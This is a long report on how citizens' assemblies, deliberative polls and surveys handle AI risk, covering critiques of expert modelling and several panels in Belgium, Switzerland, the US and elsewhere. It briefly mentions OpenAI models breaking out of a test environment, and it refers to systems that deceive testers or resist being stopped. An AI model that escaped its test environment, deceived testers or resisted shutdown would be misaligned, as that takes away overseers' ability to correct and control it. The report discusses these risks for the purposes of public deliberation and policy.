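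The board could hardly have decided what to allow without forming a view of the danger, so this counts against a strict division of labour. But it is only one case, and the match with the scientists' recommendations is ambiguous, since residents might have produced the same safeguards either by reasoning well or by simply deferring to the scientists. Observer also credits the clear rules with bringing the biotechnology industry to Cambridge, but having Harvard and MIT nearby must have helped.

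### What the modeller leaves out

Experts who supply the facts often get them from models, and Erica Thompson, who researches the ethics of modelling, argues that models contain value judgements too. In an interview with Tarran (2023), *How to ‘Escape from Model Land’*, Thompson gave the example of energy models that search for the cheapest way to meet a climate target. The modeller has to put a price on each way of cutting emissions. If the modeller assumes that persuading people to use less energy costs $2 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, the model will rely on it heavily, but at $2,000 the model will never use it. Nobody knows the right price, and most such models leave the option out, so the policymaker doesn't see it.

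Thompson makes a similar point about Covid-19. The early models that governments used covered illness, deaths and hospital beds. Thompson thinks governments might well have decided differently if they had had equally developed models of the economic effects of lockdown. Similarly, a simplified model of AI policy that offers an assembly only voluntary standards, licensing and a pause excludes public ownership of AI companies, even if many members would have liked that option.

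The other complaint is that models' results look more certain than they are. For a doctorate on North Atlantic storms, Thompson compared climate models and found that some showed the storms moving north and others south, while some showed them getting stronger and others weaker. Each model came with a fairly narrow range of uncertainty, and the ranges did not agree. A citizen who saw only one model would have had no reason to doubt it.

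*Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) uses "model-land" to mean the imaginary world in which a model's assumptions are true. The model's probabilities apply to the real world only if there are grounds for confidence that the model is good enough for the question. In what the paper calls weather-like tasks, forecasters can justify that confidence by checking thousands of predictions against what happened. In climate-like tasks, the outcome comes too late or only once, so confidence has to rest on expert judgement. Forecasting advanced AI risk is a climate-like task. A model also gives no warning of an event it can't represent, which the paper calls a "Big Surprise".

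Climate models gave a range that should have contained the global temperature in 2100 with 90% probability. In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that the true chance was only about two in three, mostly because of what the models might be missing. This correction raised the probability of an outcome outside the range from 10% to about 33%. AI researchers have no comparable basis for such a correction, because they have much less experience of where their models fail.

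A small change in a model's structure can matter more than any uncertainty about its inputs. In an invented model, AI capability first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time. If the seventh and all later doublings instead take the same time, about 6.4 months, the results stay identical for more than five years. After ten years, capability in the changed version has doubled 16 times, to about 65,000 times its starting value, while the original has no finite answer. Data from the first five years could not show which version was right, and a slider that changed only the length of the first doubling would not show users that the result also depends on this rule.

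Understating uncertainty can also make a danger look smaller. If damage grows with the square of warming, three degrees of warming causes nine units of damage, but an even chance of one degree or five causes an average of 13. Thompson therefore thinks doubts about climate models strengthen the case for cutting emissions. The argument applies to AI only if the harm from a bad surprise would exceed the benefit from a good one, and people who expect AI to cure diseases may not accept that.

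### Who decides what the question is

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, traces the problem to how experts define a risk. Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, where fallout from the Chernobyl accident landed in 1986. Government scientists at first expected the contamination to pass within weeks, partly because they relied on knowledge of clay soils. The Cumbrian hills are peaty, so the radioactive caesium stayed in the grass, and some restrictions on selling sheep lasted for decades. The farmers knew their land and flocks, but the scientists made little use of that knowledge.

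Wynne also argues that when people disagree with officials about which question to ask, officials often wrongly assume that they don't understand the answer. For example, an assembly member might respond to a chart of the probability of losing control by asking why private companies should be building such systems at all. That member is raising a concern the chart doesn't cover, not misunderstanding the chart.

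Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, objects to reducing different kinds of doubt to a single number. People may know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, disagree about which outcomes matter, or not know what could happen. Stirling wants experts to resist pressure for a single verdict and give plural and conditional advice, setting out which course looks best under which assumptions.

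Exploratory modellers can fairly say that they already do this. They don't treat any one run as a forecast, so much of Thompson and Smith's criticism applies to a style of modelling they have given up. Their weakness is in the structure of their models. If every run varies the same ten inputs, even millions of runs will leave out an eleventh that matters, and the number of runs can make the result look exhaustive.

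*Escape from Muddle Land* (2023), a review on Angry Bear, criticizes Thompson's book for treating every model as true inside its own bubble, and insists that some models are better than others. This seems unfair, since Thompson told Tarran that the point is to "do the maths better" and that throwing models away would be unjustified. But the review raises a real difficulty for AI. If some models are better than others, an assembly needs a way to find out which, and the usual way is to compare their past predictions with events.

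### Can citizens check the modelling?

The reader who doubted that ordinary people could check the Odyssean modelling contrasted it with the *Planungszelle*, or planning cell, a German form of citizens' jury. The reader argued that an average participant in traditional deliberation of that kind can understand the procedure, so everyone can check that nobody has manipulated the result.

The Odyssean Institute replied that some questions need no model. For those that do, its safeguards are to let members deliberate first and to teach them the models' limits. These safeguards address honest error better than manipulation, because a member who knows that models have limits still can't find the particular assumption that somebody chose to suit a sponsor.

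The reader's own remedies are stronger. The reader suggested that several expert teams could build competing models, that citizens could first agree on what process to run, or that citizens could supervise the modelling themselves. With rival teams, members wouldn't need to read any code. Each team would have a motive to find flaws in the others' work, as opposing lawyers do in court. Members could also ask why two models disagree, and Thompson's storm models show how much such a comparison can expose.

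Rival teams help only if they start from different perspectives. Five groups of epidemiologists would probably all have left out the economic effects of lockdown. Thompson observes that people find it hard to unpick their own value judgements, and that someone with another perspective can more easily question their assumptions. For AI, there might be one team of machine-learning researchers, one of labour economists and one of people who think the companies exaggerate the danger. This would cost several times as much as a single model, and assembly members would have to choose between teams instead of between witnesses, but they would at least have the assumptions in writing.

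In *Escape from Model Land*, Thompson calls for a conversation about the value judgements in models that includes people without advanced mathematics degrees. So the critique of models is partly an argument for showing them to lay people, provided that those people can change what goes into the models.

### The wrong body for the job

Other critics doubt that an assembly should be doing this work, with or without models. *Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes the general call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that wider participation doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. Himmelreich also argues that it creates moral blind spots and is the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. The paper's alternative is to make the administrative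 and executive parts of government more democratic. For advanced AI, that could mean a regulator that can block a release, publishes its reasons, and answers to an elected parliament.

The objection that assemblies duplicate existing institutions holds only to the extent that those institutions work. Austin complains that nobody in the US federal government seems willing to restrain the companies, although polls found that 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data centre construction. Making regulators more accountable is not an option where none exist. But a government that ignores majority opinion in polls can also ignore an assembly of 100 people.

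The objection about resources matters less here than it does for Himmelreich's broader target. Consulting the public about every use of AI would be very expensive, but a national assembly costs at most several million euros. *The urban right to AI* suggests comparing the cost of participation with the cost of harmful or illegitimate systems, and for a catastrophic risk, participation clearly costs less. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) go further and classify eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though they grant that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

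An assembly also has no authority of its own. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that democratic institutions should settle matters that involve the coercive enforcement of law, because such matters need a stronger kind of legitimacy than participation gives. A mandatory pause in AI development would involve such enforcement. Supporters of assemblies can reply that an assembly would only recommend a pause and a parliament would vote on it.

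The political scientist Henry Farrell thinks this concedes too much. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, published in Programmable Mutter, he draws on the theorist Hanna Pitkin to argue that people who merely resemble the public can provide information about what it thinks, but the public hasn't authorised them to act for it and can't hold them to account. Such a group usually dissolves before most people hear its conclusions, and whoever convened it can ignore the inconvenient ones. Farrell thinks many people in the field are sincere, but he sees why the arrangement also suits companies that want some democratic credit without giving up control.

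OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme is the usual example. In 2023 it paid ten teams to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. For *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) interviewed some of the teams and found that they shared several unspoken assumptions, including that the public's task was to produce abstract principles for a single model and that people should reach consensus on them. The task did not include deciding whether to build the model. Chwalisz raises the same problem of agenda-setting in company projects, and notes that the results aren't binding and that some projects filtered out people who knew nothing about AI.

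The Odyssean Institute, which wants more public deliberation, has also criticised "democratic AI" projects, and considers much of the input they collect closer to market research than to democracy. It points to a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans for principles to guide a chatbot. One answer was that AI should be "more convenient". The Institute blames the organisers for not telling people enough about the task or the technology. It proposes better preparation and a process backed by enforceable institutions. This is a demanding standard for its own assembly on AI, for which it has named no public authority that promised to respond.

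The complaint about speed is harder to answer. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before her article with Tang, Landemore concedes that there may not be time for a full global assembly and proposes three tiers. The first would use language models to consult people around the world and, within months, draft a statement of what AI should and should never do. In the second, citizens would revise the draft through online discussions. The third would consist of national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums. A global assembly could then ratify or replace the result.

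The quick tier relies on AI companies, since only they can reach hundreds of millions of people in a week. Landemore admits that their users may not represent humanity, and that language models tend to compress its moral diversity. This reliance also conflicts with the later proposal, in which the assembly is a credible witness because it is independent of the labs. An independent assembly, however, may come after the decisions it was supposed to influence. Setting limits before an emergency, as Xiyue suggests, avoids some of these problems, as long as the limits still make sense for the systems that exist when the emergency comes.

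These positions and the case for giving citizens models lead to different predictions about the four disputed questions. Advocates have mostly not stated these predictions in this form, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Can lay people reason about the risk? | Do models help? | How does the presentation of uncertainty matter? | Do decisions change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
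| Give citizens models | Yes, with enough support | Members understand trade-offs better than after expert talks alone | Seeing many scenarios helps members agree on a policy without agreeing on the odds | More often, because recommendations are more specific |
| Citizens settle values, experts settle facts | Well about how much risk to accept, less well about how large it is | Only a little, since members can state their limits without one | Members' limits stay the same whichever expert estimate they hear | Mostly when citizens set limits in advance or review decisions afterwards |
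| Models mislead | Yes, if they can see and challenge the assumptions | Members become more confident without understanding more | One team's range pulls members towards it, and rival models weaken the pull | Policies missing from the model drop out of the recommendations |
| Assemblies are the wrong body | Perhaps, but too slowly to be useful | They don't fix the lack of time or authority | It makes little difference to the outcome | Sponsors adopt what they already wanted and ignore the rest |

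## How citizens have reasoned about AI in panels and assemblies

Several groups of ordinary people have discussed AI at length since 2023, and records of their discussions give some idea of how lay people reason about it. The evidence is indirect because none of these groups had to judge how likely a catastrophe is. They talked mostly about jobs, schools, fake videos and who should be in charge.

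A brief web search in early December 2026 found no mini-public that had to answer a question about loss of control or superintelligence, though one may exist. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the closest match, a five-week inquiry that a group called Project Save the World began in October 2025. Its participants were members who had signed up and promised to study beforehand, not people chosen by lot. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World’s “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* include a rule that every online post should show where it came from. They also record a disagreement about whether developers should publish their models' weights, which would let anyone run the models themselves. People who join a group with that name probably worry about global threats already, so their conclusions are a poor guide to the public's.

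### Starting from the society people want

The People's Panel on AI met in November 2023, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, brought together 11 people chosen by lot. They went to the AI Fringe, a programme of public talks around the summit, discussed what they heard and wrote recommendations, including one for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members.

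The summit concentrated on the dangers of the most capable systems, but the panel's members wanted to start with the society they want rather than with the risks. People have to decide what matters before they can say what a risk threatens, or fill in the earlier table of losses from licensing or a pause. The approach helps less with extinction, which is bad in almost any picture of a good society. People could also agree on that picture without knowing whether the danger is real.

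*Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures for the Use of genAI*, by Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, describes a later and larger project that used a similar approach, with dialogues in 2024 involving 284 people in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia. The organisers picked participants from volunteers to get a mix of ages, genders and knowledge of AI. In sessions of three and a half to six hours, small groups tried out a technology and then discussed a what-if question, such as what would happen if the police adopted face recognition. They mapped the consequences, described a future they would want, and worked backwards to the measures it would need. They proposed measures such as opt-outs, quality standards and public education, so the method can produce concrete demands, at least for technologies that people can try for themselves.

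### Sixty Belgians on three weekends

Belgium ran its panel in early 2024, while it held the presidency of the EU Council. In *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the Belgian presidency reports that the organisers sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 participants from those who accepted, with extra places for young people. The panel had to give its view on how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on over the next five years.

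On the first day, members saw demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health, defence and job placement. The organisers left out how the technology works because they considered the members' expertise to be social and human. That is sensible for a discussion of AI in hospitals, but it would be a serious omission in one about advanced AI risk. People who don't know that developers train these systems instead of programming them line by line will find it hard to see how a system could do something its developers never intended.

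The panel wrote nine key messages. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and they thought the EU's AI Act should put deepfakes in a higher risk category. None of the nine messages is about losing control of more capable systems.

Much of the reasoning was careful. Members considered making the polluter pay for AI's environmental impact, then decided that a system's value to society mattered more, so medical AI could be worth its emissions. One member objected that nobody could say whether the polluter was the user or the developer. Members admitted they had not reached a full view on the economy and asked for a separate panel. They also saw that international agreements might slow Europe down and help its rivals.

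In weaker passages, members wrote that AI is less prone to error than people, and that in war a machine's lack of emotion might lead it to choose not to fight. But a machine without emotions has no particular reason to prefer peace. Its behaviour depends on what its makers trained it to do, the subject the organisers had left out.

### The Swiss assembly

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland shows more clearly what happened to a worry about advanced AI. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly and an earlier survey. EPFL is a technical university in Lausanne, and its AI Center organised the process with the University of Geneva. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered the survey, 177 were willing to attend for four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them, using weights to balance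 age, sex, education and politics.

In the survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. 81% were as concerned about hacking and other malicious uses, and 59% about job losses.

The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. It produced 20 proposals under five headings: the role of the state, access and education, work, the traceability of AI content, and responsible practices. The proposals include a federal office for AI, a label for things made by humans, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and more money for sports clubs and theatre, so that people keep meeting one another. No proposal deals directly with uncontrollable AI.

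The preamble does include the worry, under the motto "AI, good servant, bad master". Members did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and they called for limits on how far AI systems can decide things autonomously. This is quite close to what many safety researchers want. But the members did not turn it into a proposal, so the report gives no test, threshold or responsible authority for it, and much more detail about the label.

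### A thousand Americans rank their concerns

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an earlier exercise that is useful mainly as history, because it was one of the first to connect public opinion to an AI company. OpenAI had agreed to consider the results and respond. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 people, representative of the US population, took part online. They repeatedly chose between two endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and could add endings of their own. The exercise was closer to a survey than to a mini-public, since most participants never discussed anything.

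The highest-ranked ending was that people should fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because relying on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The lowest-ranked was that regulators should let the technology run wild. The organisers sorted the endings into 15 categories, and oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk.

That ranking is less informative than it looks. People can easily prefer a general ending, such as "it is used to help (not hurt) people", to one about a particular harm, because the general ending seems to include the particular one. They might rank oversight first because they have thought about institutions, or because few people dislike the phrase "sufficient regulations".

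Six participants then met OpenAI staff. One compared AI to GPS, which has led people to stop memorising their surroundings, and feared that AI would do the same to independent thinking. She noticed the habit in herself. Another worried that AI would come to make every decision better than people do, that governments would rely on it, and that people would lose control over their lives. This is essentially the gradual loss of control described in the Singapore Consensus, and the participant arrived at the idea without a technical briefing.

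### Arguments that keep coming back

People in these exercises often argued by analogy. One Belgian member wrote a poem that compared AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom, and concluded that the genie is out of the bottle. Nobody can uninvent a discovery, but governments still limited what others could do with nuclear technology, so it doesn't follow that the development of AI is beyond control. The panel also pointed to the landmine treaty, which willing countries signed first and others joined later. That is a good model for labelling AI images, where each country that joins does some good, but a worse one for a race to build dangerous systems, because a catastrophe in a country that hadn't signed would also harm those that had. The GPS comparison works well for dependence on AI, but not for a system that actively undermines human control.

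Participants also asked who would be accountable. The Belgian panel accepted that both people and machines make mistakes, but wanted people to make the final decision because others can hold them responsible. This is reasonable for medical diagnosis or loans, although a doctor who signs off on results she can't check doesn't make the patient much safer, even if the patient can sue her. The panel partly saw this, since it also wanted people to be involved throughout the process and doctors to keep up their own skills. The argument fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to hold anyone responsible.

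A third habit was to turn distant risks into present ones. The Swiss assembly moved from discussing autonomous machines to discussing teenagers' dependence on AI, and the Belgian participants wanted every profession to keep enough knowledge to take over when AI systems fail. This approach makes sense if people lose control gradually, through dependence, because maintaining skills directly addresses that danger and is worth starting now. But if the danger is a system that deceives its testers, a school course on responsible use changes very little, and the group has answered an easier question instead.

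Distrust of developers was common but not universal. In the Swiss survey, 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. The Belgian panel thought that a few mostly foreign companies had too much power and could endanger democracy. But when Ullstein and colleagues asked whom participants trusted most to make AI safe, those in Nigeria and Bolivia named the companies that develop it. Distrust is a sensible response to people with money at stake, but citizens can't infer the size of the risk from it. Companies can gain both from playing down a danger and from making their products sound immensely powerful, so a distrustful citizen could dismiss either their reassurances or their warnings.

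Finally, participants wanted oversight without waiting to hear how likely the dangers were. In the six-country dialogues, 93% of those who discussed generative AI and 96% of those who discussed face processing wanted legally binding rules. Simple arithmetic supports this preference over a wide range of probabilities, though an expert might suspect participants of ignoring probability. Suppose there are five separate risks, each with a 4% chance of causing a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 20. An oversight body that costs 5 and halves every risk saves 10, while a measure that completely removes one risk saves only 4. The oversight body is worth its cost as long as each risk has a chance of more than 2%. So people can reasonably ask for oversight before anyone has settled the odds, although the odds do matter at some point, and an expensive measure such as a pause needs higher odds to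 be worth its cost.

### Why some people reject extinction risk

The panels reveal little about how people respond to the idea of extinction itself. The best evidence on that comes from surveys. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed, each of whom could give more than one.

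| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The most common reason for disagreeing rests on a fair reading of the question, since the statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who think nuclear war is worse will disagree even if they would support strict rules on AI. Many respondents brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention. Younger people gave this kind of reason more often than older people (43% versus 28%).

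"Not yet" is harder to defend, because it justifies waiting only if people could prepare quickly once the danger appeared, and few respondents argued that they could. One remembered writing a school or college paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years later we were still here. Failed predictions are a good reason to doubt the people who made them, but they are weak evidence about systems that did not exist at the time. Another respondent thought the danger was remote because Siri couldn't take dictation properly. That was a reasonable observation in 2023, but it is badly out of date now.

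Some answers were mistaken, such as the claim that AI will only do what people program it to do. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment are a counterexample. But the three categories where such mistakes would mostly appear (control, capability and the lack of a body) add up to about 14% of those who disagreed, and the control category also includes people who expected regulation to work. So correcting technical errors would probably change fewer minds than supporters of the statement might hope. The question of why people can't just switch off a dangerous computer is a good one, and an assembly could put it to an expert.

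People who accept that extinction is possible can also disagree about how bad it would be. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked members of the public in Britain and the United States to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. People thought extinction was the worst outcome, but most thought more was lost between no catastrophe and 80% dying than between 80% dying and everyone dying. Only about a quarter of an American sample thought the second loss was greater.

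If only the deaths count, the majority is right, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second. The second step is worse only if the loss of all future generations counts for a great deal. More people took that view when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when the future humanity would lose was very good. The majority's first answer therefore reflects their values or what they were paying attention to, not an error in reasoning. The effect of prompting also gives organisers an uncomfortable amount of influence, since one added sentence about future generations in a briefing could change the result substantially.

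### Learning alone and learning in a group

The Austrian study *Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) examined how explanations of an AI system help people who know little about the technology. Forty-three people received information about an algorithm that an Austrian public agency had planned to use to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. Twelve worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. They could choose from 36 printed questions and answers on the system's data, workings, use and political context. Each participant then answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker, and each group also had to decide whether the agency should use the system.

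People working alone got about three of the four answers right on average, while people in groups got just over two. Some individuals calculated the job-seeker's exact score, but no group did. Members of one mostly university-educated group searched for the right figures, got confused and settled for an estimate.

Nearly all the individuals had university degrees, compared with about half of the group members, and the individuals had 20 minutes for the tasks while the groups had 15. Because of these differences and the small sample, the comparison does not show that groups make people worse at understanding AI.

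The recordings are more useful than the scores. In groups that worked well, members explained things to one another and passed the mathematics to whoever was best at it. One group compared two fictional job-seekers and worked out that the system gave a woman with a degree and IT skills a lower chance than a man who had only compulsory schooling. Some members gave up in the groups of job-seekers, who had the most at stake, and one said she was too stupid for the task. People who worked alone missed hearing other views.

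Participants asked most often for explanations of the context, and particularly valued learning that job-seekers had no way to contest a decision. The Belgian panel showed the same interest in accountability. Participants' own reports of how well they understood were unreliable, since most reported the same level before and after, even though several said in conversation that their understanding had improved. Schmude and colleagues suggest combining the two settings. For an assembly, that could mean giving members quiet time with the material before the discussion, which matters even more if the material includes a model.

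### Who decides whether advanced AI comes up

In most of these exercises, advanced AI risk had little chance of becoming a main subject because of choices the organisers made before the discussions began.

| Exercise | What the organisers fixed | Where advanced AI risk came up |
|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, 2023 | A programme of talks around a summit on the most capable systems | In the surrounding debate, though members preferred another starting point |
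| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 92 of the 136 sentence endings, and the rules for removing others | In one participant's fear of losing control over life |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | Three questions about how AI should develop | In none of the nine key messages |
| Six-country dialogues, 2024 | Two technologies, with three topics for each | Outside the chosen topics |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | The speakers and the steps of the process | In the preamble, but in no proposal |

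The most direct evidence comes from *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* by Petit and Oleart (2026), who attended all three weekends of the Belgian panel. They argue that the panel's questions treated AI development as inevitable, so whether to develop it at all was never up for discussion. Members received no initial briefing, but they did get a list of books, films and television series. It included books by the president of Microsoft and a co-founder of DeepMind, the films *2001* and *Blade Runner 2049*, and the series *Black Mirror*. More than 40 experts took part, but trade unions and digital rights campaigners were missing. When a member pointed out that the discussion of AI in war had covered Ukraine but not Israel, a moderator cut the comment short.

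The organisers also told Petit and Oleart that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the choice of experts for the last weekend to restore the balance. This makes it hard to interpret the friendlier attitudes to AI that the panel reported at the end.

Petit and Oleart conclude that the panel mainly served to build support for existing EU policy, which they think reflects the interests of large technology companies. Their observations are more convincing than this conclusion. The panel did want more investment in European AI, but it also called monopolies a danger to democracy, suggested taxing profits from AI and wanted the EU to explore a universal basic income. A process designed to please the largest companies would be unlikely to produce that list. Organisers can apparently keep a subject off the agenda but can't control what members say about the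 rest.

The American exercise excluded the same question more openly. Its organisers removed statements they could not act on, and gave as an example a participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The rule made sense for a project meant to help OpenAI decide which risks to test for, but it kept the most cautious position on advanced AI out of the ranking. Organisers can ask the question, as they did in the six-country dialogues. Participants there first had to say whether the technology could be part of a desirable future at all, and in some places up to a quarter of those who discussed face processing did not say yes.

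Participants had some say over the agenda. In the American exercise, they wrote only 44 of the 136 endings but all five of the highest-ranked. If who wrote an ending made no difference to its rank, the chance of this result would be about 0.3%. Endings that arrive late may collect fewer votes, which makes extreme scores more likely, but the organisers had probably missed something that people cared about.

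The Swiss members had the most freedom, because they chose their own issues. They identified eight, merged some, set aside one that isn't named in the final report, and kept five. They chose after hearing about the history of AI, how it works, the data and energy it needs, Swiss projects, digital sovereignty and regulation. The published list of topics doesn't include the danger of more capable systems. The main speaker came from the EPFL AI Center, and one of the members' proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, with EPFL as its first example. Members rated the organisers as highly neutral, and the organisers may well have been, but members can't easily notice when a subject has been left out.

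The Swiss members' proposals did not mention uncontrollable AI, but that is weak evidence that they thought it unimportant. They were drawn from the survey's respondents, 63% of whom were very worried about uncontrollable AI when the questionnaire listed it. They might still have chosen the same five issues after a full briefing on loss of control, because cybercrime and unemployment are serious problems that a canton can do something about.

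## What deliberation changes in knowledge and risk estimates

Deliberative polls can measure whether discussing AI teaches people anything or changes their minds, whereas records of a discussion only show how people argue. Researchers have run several of these polls on chatbots and on the algorithms that governments and employers use. The closest equivalent for advanced AI risk is a small survey, with no control group, of people who came to a talk about it.

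### Deliberative polls on AI in use today

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's law on AI and consumers. The law covered algorithms that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a home. Colorado has since replaced it, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The poll did not cover generative AI or systems that might escape human control.

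The Lab's summary gives the sizes of the control groups, 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado, but no opinion figures. With control groups this size, if about half of each group supported a proposal at the end, chance alone could easily produce a gap between participants and controls of up to 9 points nationally and 18 points in Colorado. The poll therefore could not reliably detect changes smaller than these. Tracking each person's change would narrow these margins if people's answers are fairly stable.

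Some deliberative polls on other subjects have produced much larger shifts. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes a 2019 event in Dallas with 523 Americans. Republican support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. A change of 40 points would be detectable even in the small Colorado group, but a change of 10 points could easily go undetected.

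*Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Norwegian deliberative poll, comparing 118 people who deliberated in 2022 with 89 controls. The participants discussed whether the government should use AI to help decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and whom to release on parole. On a seven-point scale, participants' support for using AI in the sick-leave decisions rose from 4.3 to 5.2, or from roughly neutral to "support somewhat". Support for using it in parole decisions was lowest at the start and rose from 3.6 to 4.5. The control group's support hardly changed. Taking part raised support by an estimated 0.85 to 1.0 points for all three uses.

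Participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI and of the public services involved also improved by roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, compared with the control group.

The control group is good evidence that the event raised support for AI, but it doesn't show that knowledge was the cause. The event combined reading, discussion and a session with experts, any of which could have raised support, and nobody tested what participants had learned. Participants were also unusually well educated, as 61% had been through higher education, compared with 37% of the roughly 24,000 people in the original random sample.

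Surveys elsewhere show no consistent link between knowledge of AI and opinion about it. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), Americans who knew more about current AI were more likely to support stronger regulation and to recognise the risks of advanced AI. The Institute campaigns on those risks, but the finding is at least as plausible as the Norwegian one. In *Gauging support for autonomous delivery drones powered by artificial intelligence*, a Singapore survey, tested knowledge had no direct link with support for the drones. People can learn both that an algorithm might settle refugees sensibly and that a much more capable system might be dangerous, so there is no reason to expect knowledge of "AI" to push opinion in one direction.

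### What participants learned when someone tested them

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll that did test knowledge. Stanford ran the poll with Meta in October 2023, asking 1,545 people in four countries how chatbots should behave. Participants answered five factual questions before and after deliberating. The table gives the share of correct answers to three of them.

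| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 25.3% → 32.7% | 39.5% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 45.5% | 34.0% → 49.6% |
| How chatbots work | 38.2% → 36.5% | 43.9% → 49.4% | 40.5% → 46.8% | 29.5% → 37.3% |
| What data language models train on | 22.9% → 27.3% | 27.7% → 41.3% | 12.9% → 21.2% | 19.5% → 24.4% |

Participants learned a new word much more readily than they learned how the technology works. After a weekend of discussion, in every country, fewer than half could pick an accurate definition of how chatbots work, although the briefing materials contained the answer. This is the most worrying result for an assembly on advanced AI. The organisers of the Belgian panel left out how the technology works, but including it in the briefing may not be enough for people to learn it.

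Some of the gains may reflect guessing rather than learning. On questions with a single right answer, gains tended to come with a drop in "don't know" answers. Chang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that people acquired new knowledge instead of correcting false beliefs, but guessing would produce a similar pattern. If 20% of participants switched from "don't know" to a random guess among four options, correct answers would rise by five percentage points without anyone learning anything. That is as large as the American gain on training data, but the German gain on hallucinations was much larger, so some of the learning is clearly real.

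The forum had 1,108 controls, but the published knowledge scores cover only the participants, and some people may have done better the second time because they had seen the questions before. The opinion results have a comparison group, but the comparison is imperfect. About 74% of the people assigned to the control group completed the final survey, compared with only 39% of those invited to deliberate. The people who spent a weekend discussing chatbots were probably more interested in the subject than the controls.

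The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose in every country, by 4 to 9 percentage points. Participants also became more likely to agree that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data. Learning about this flaw didn't make them less positive about AI, at least when the subject was a chatbot they could try themselves.

A later Stanford forum came somewhat closer to advanced AI. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated in November 2025 about AI agents, which plan and act on a user's behalf. They preferred agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical or financial uses if, for example, the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. This condition is sensible for a system that lets people stop it, but the forum's main findings don't address the harder question of what to do about a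 system that resists being stopped.

### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarised its argument for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions.

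*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the survey answers of 89 people who responded both before and after the event. In the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies go largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

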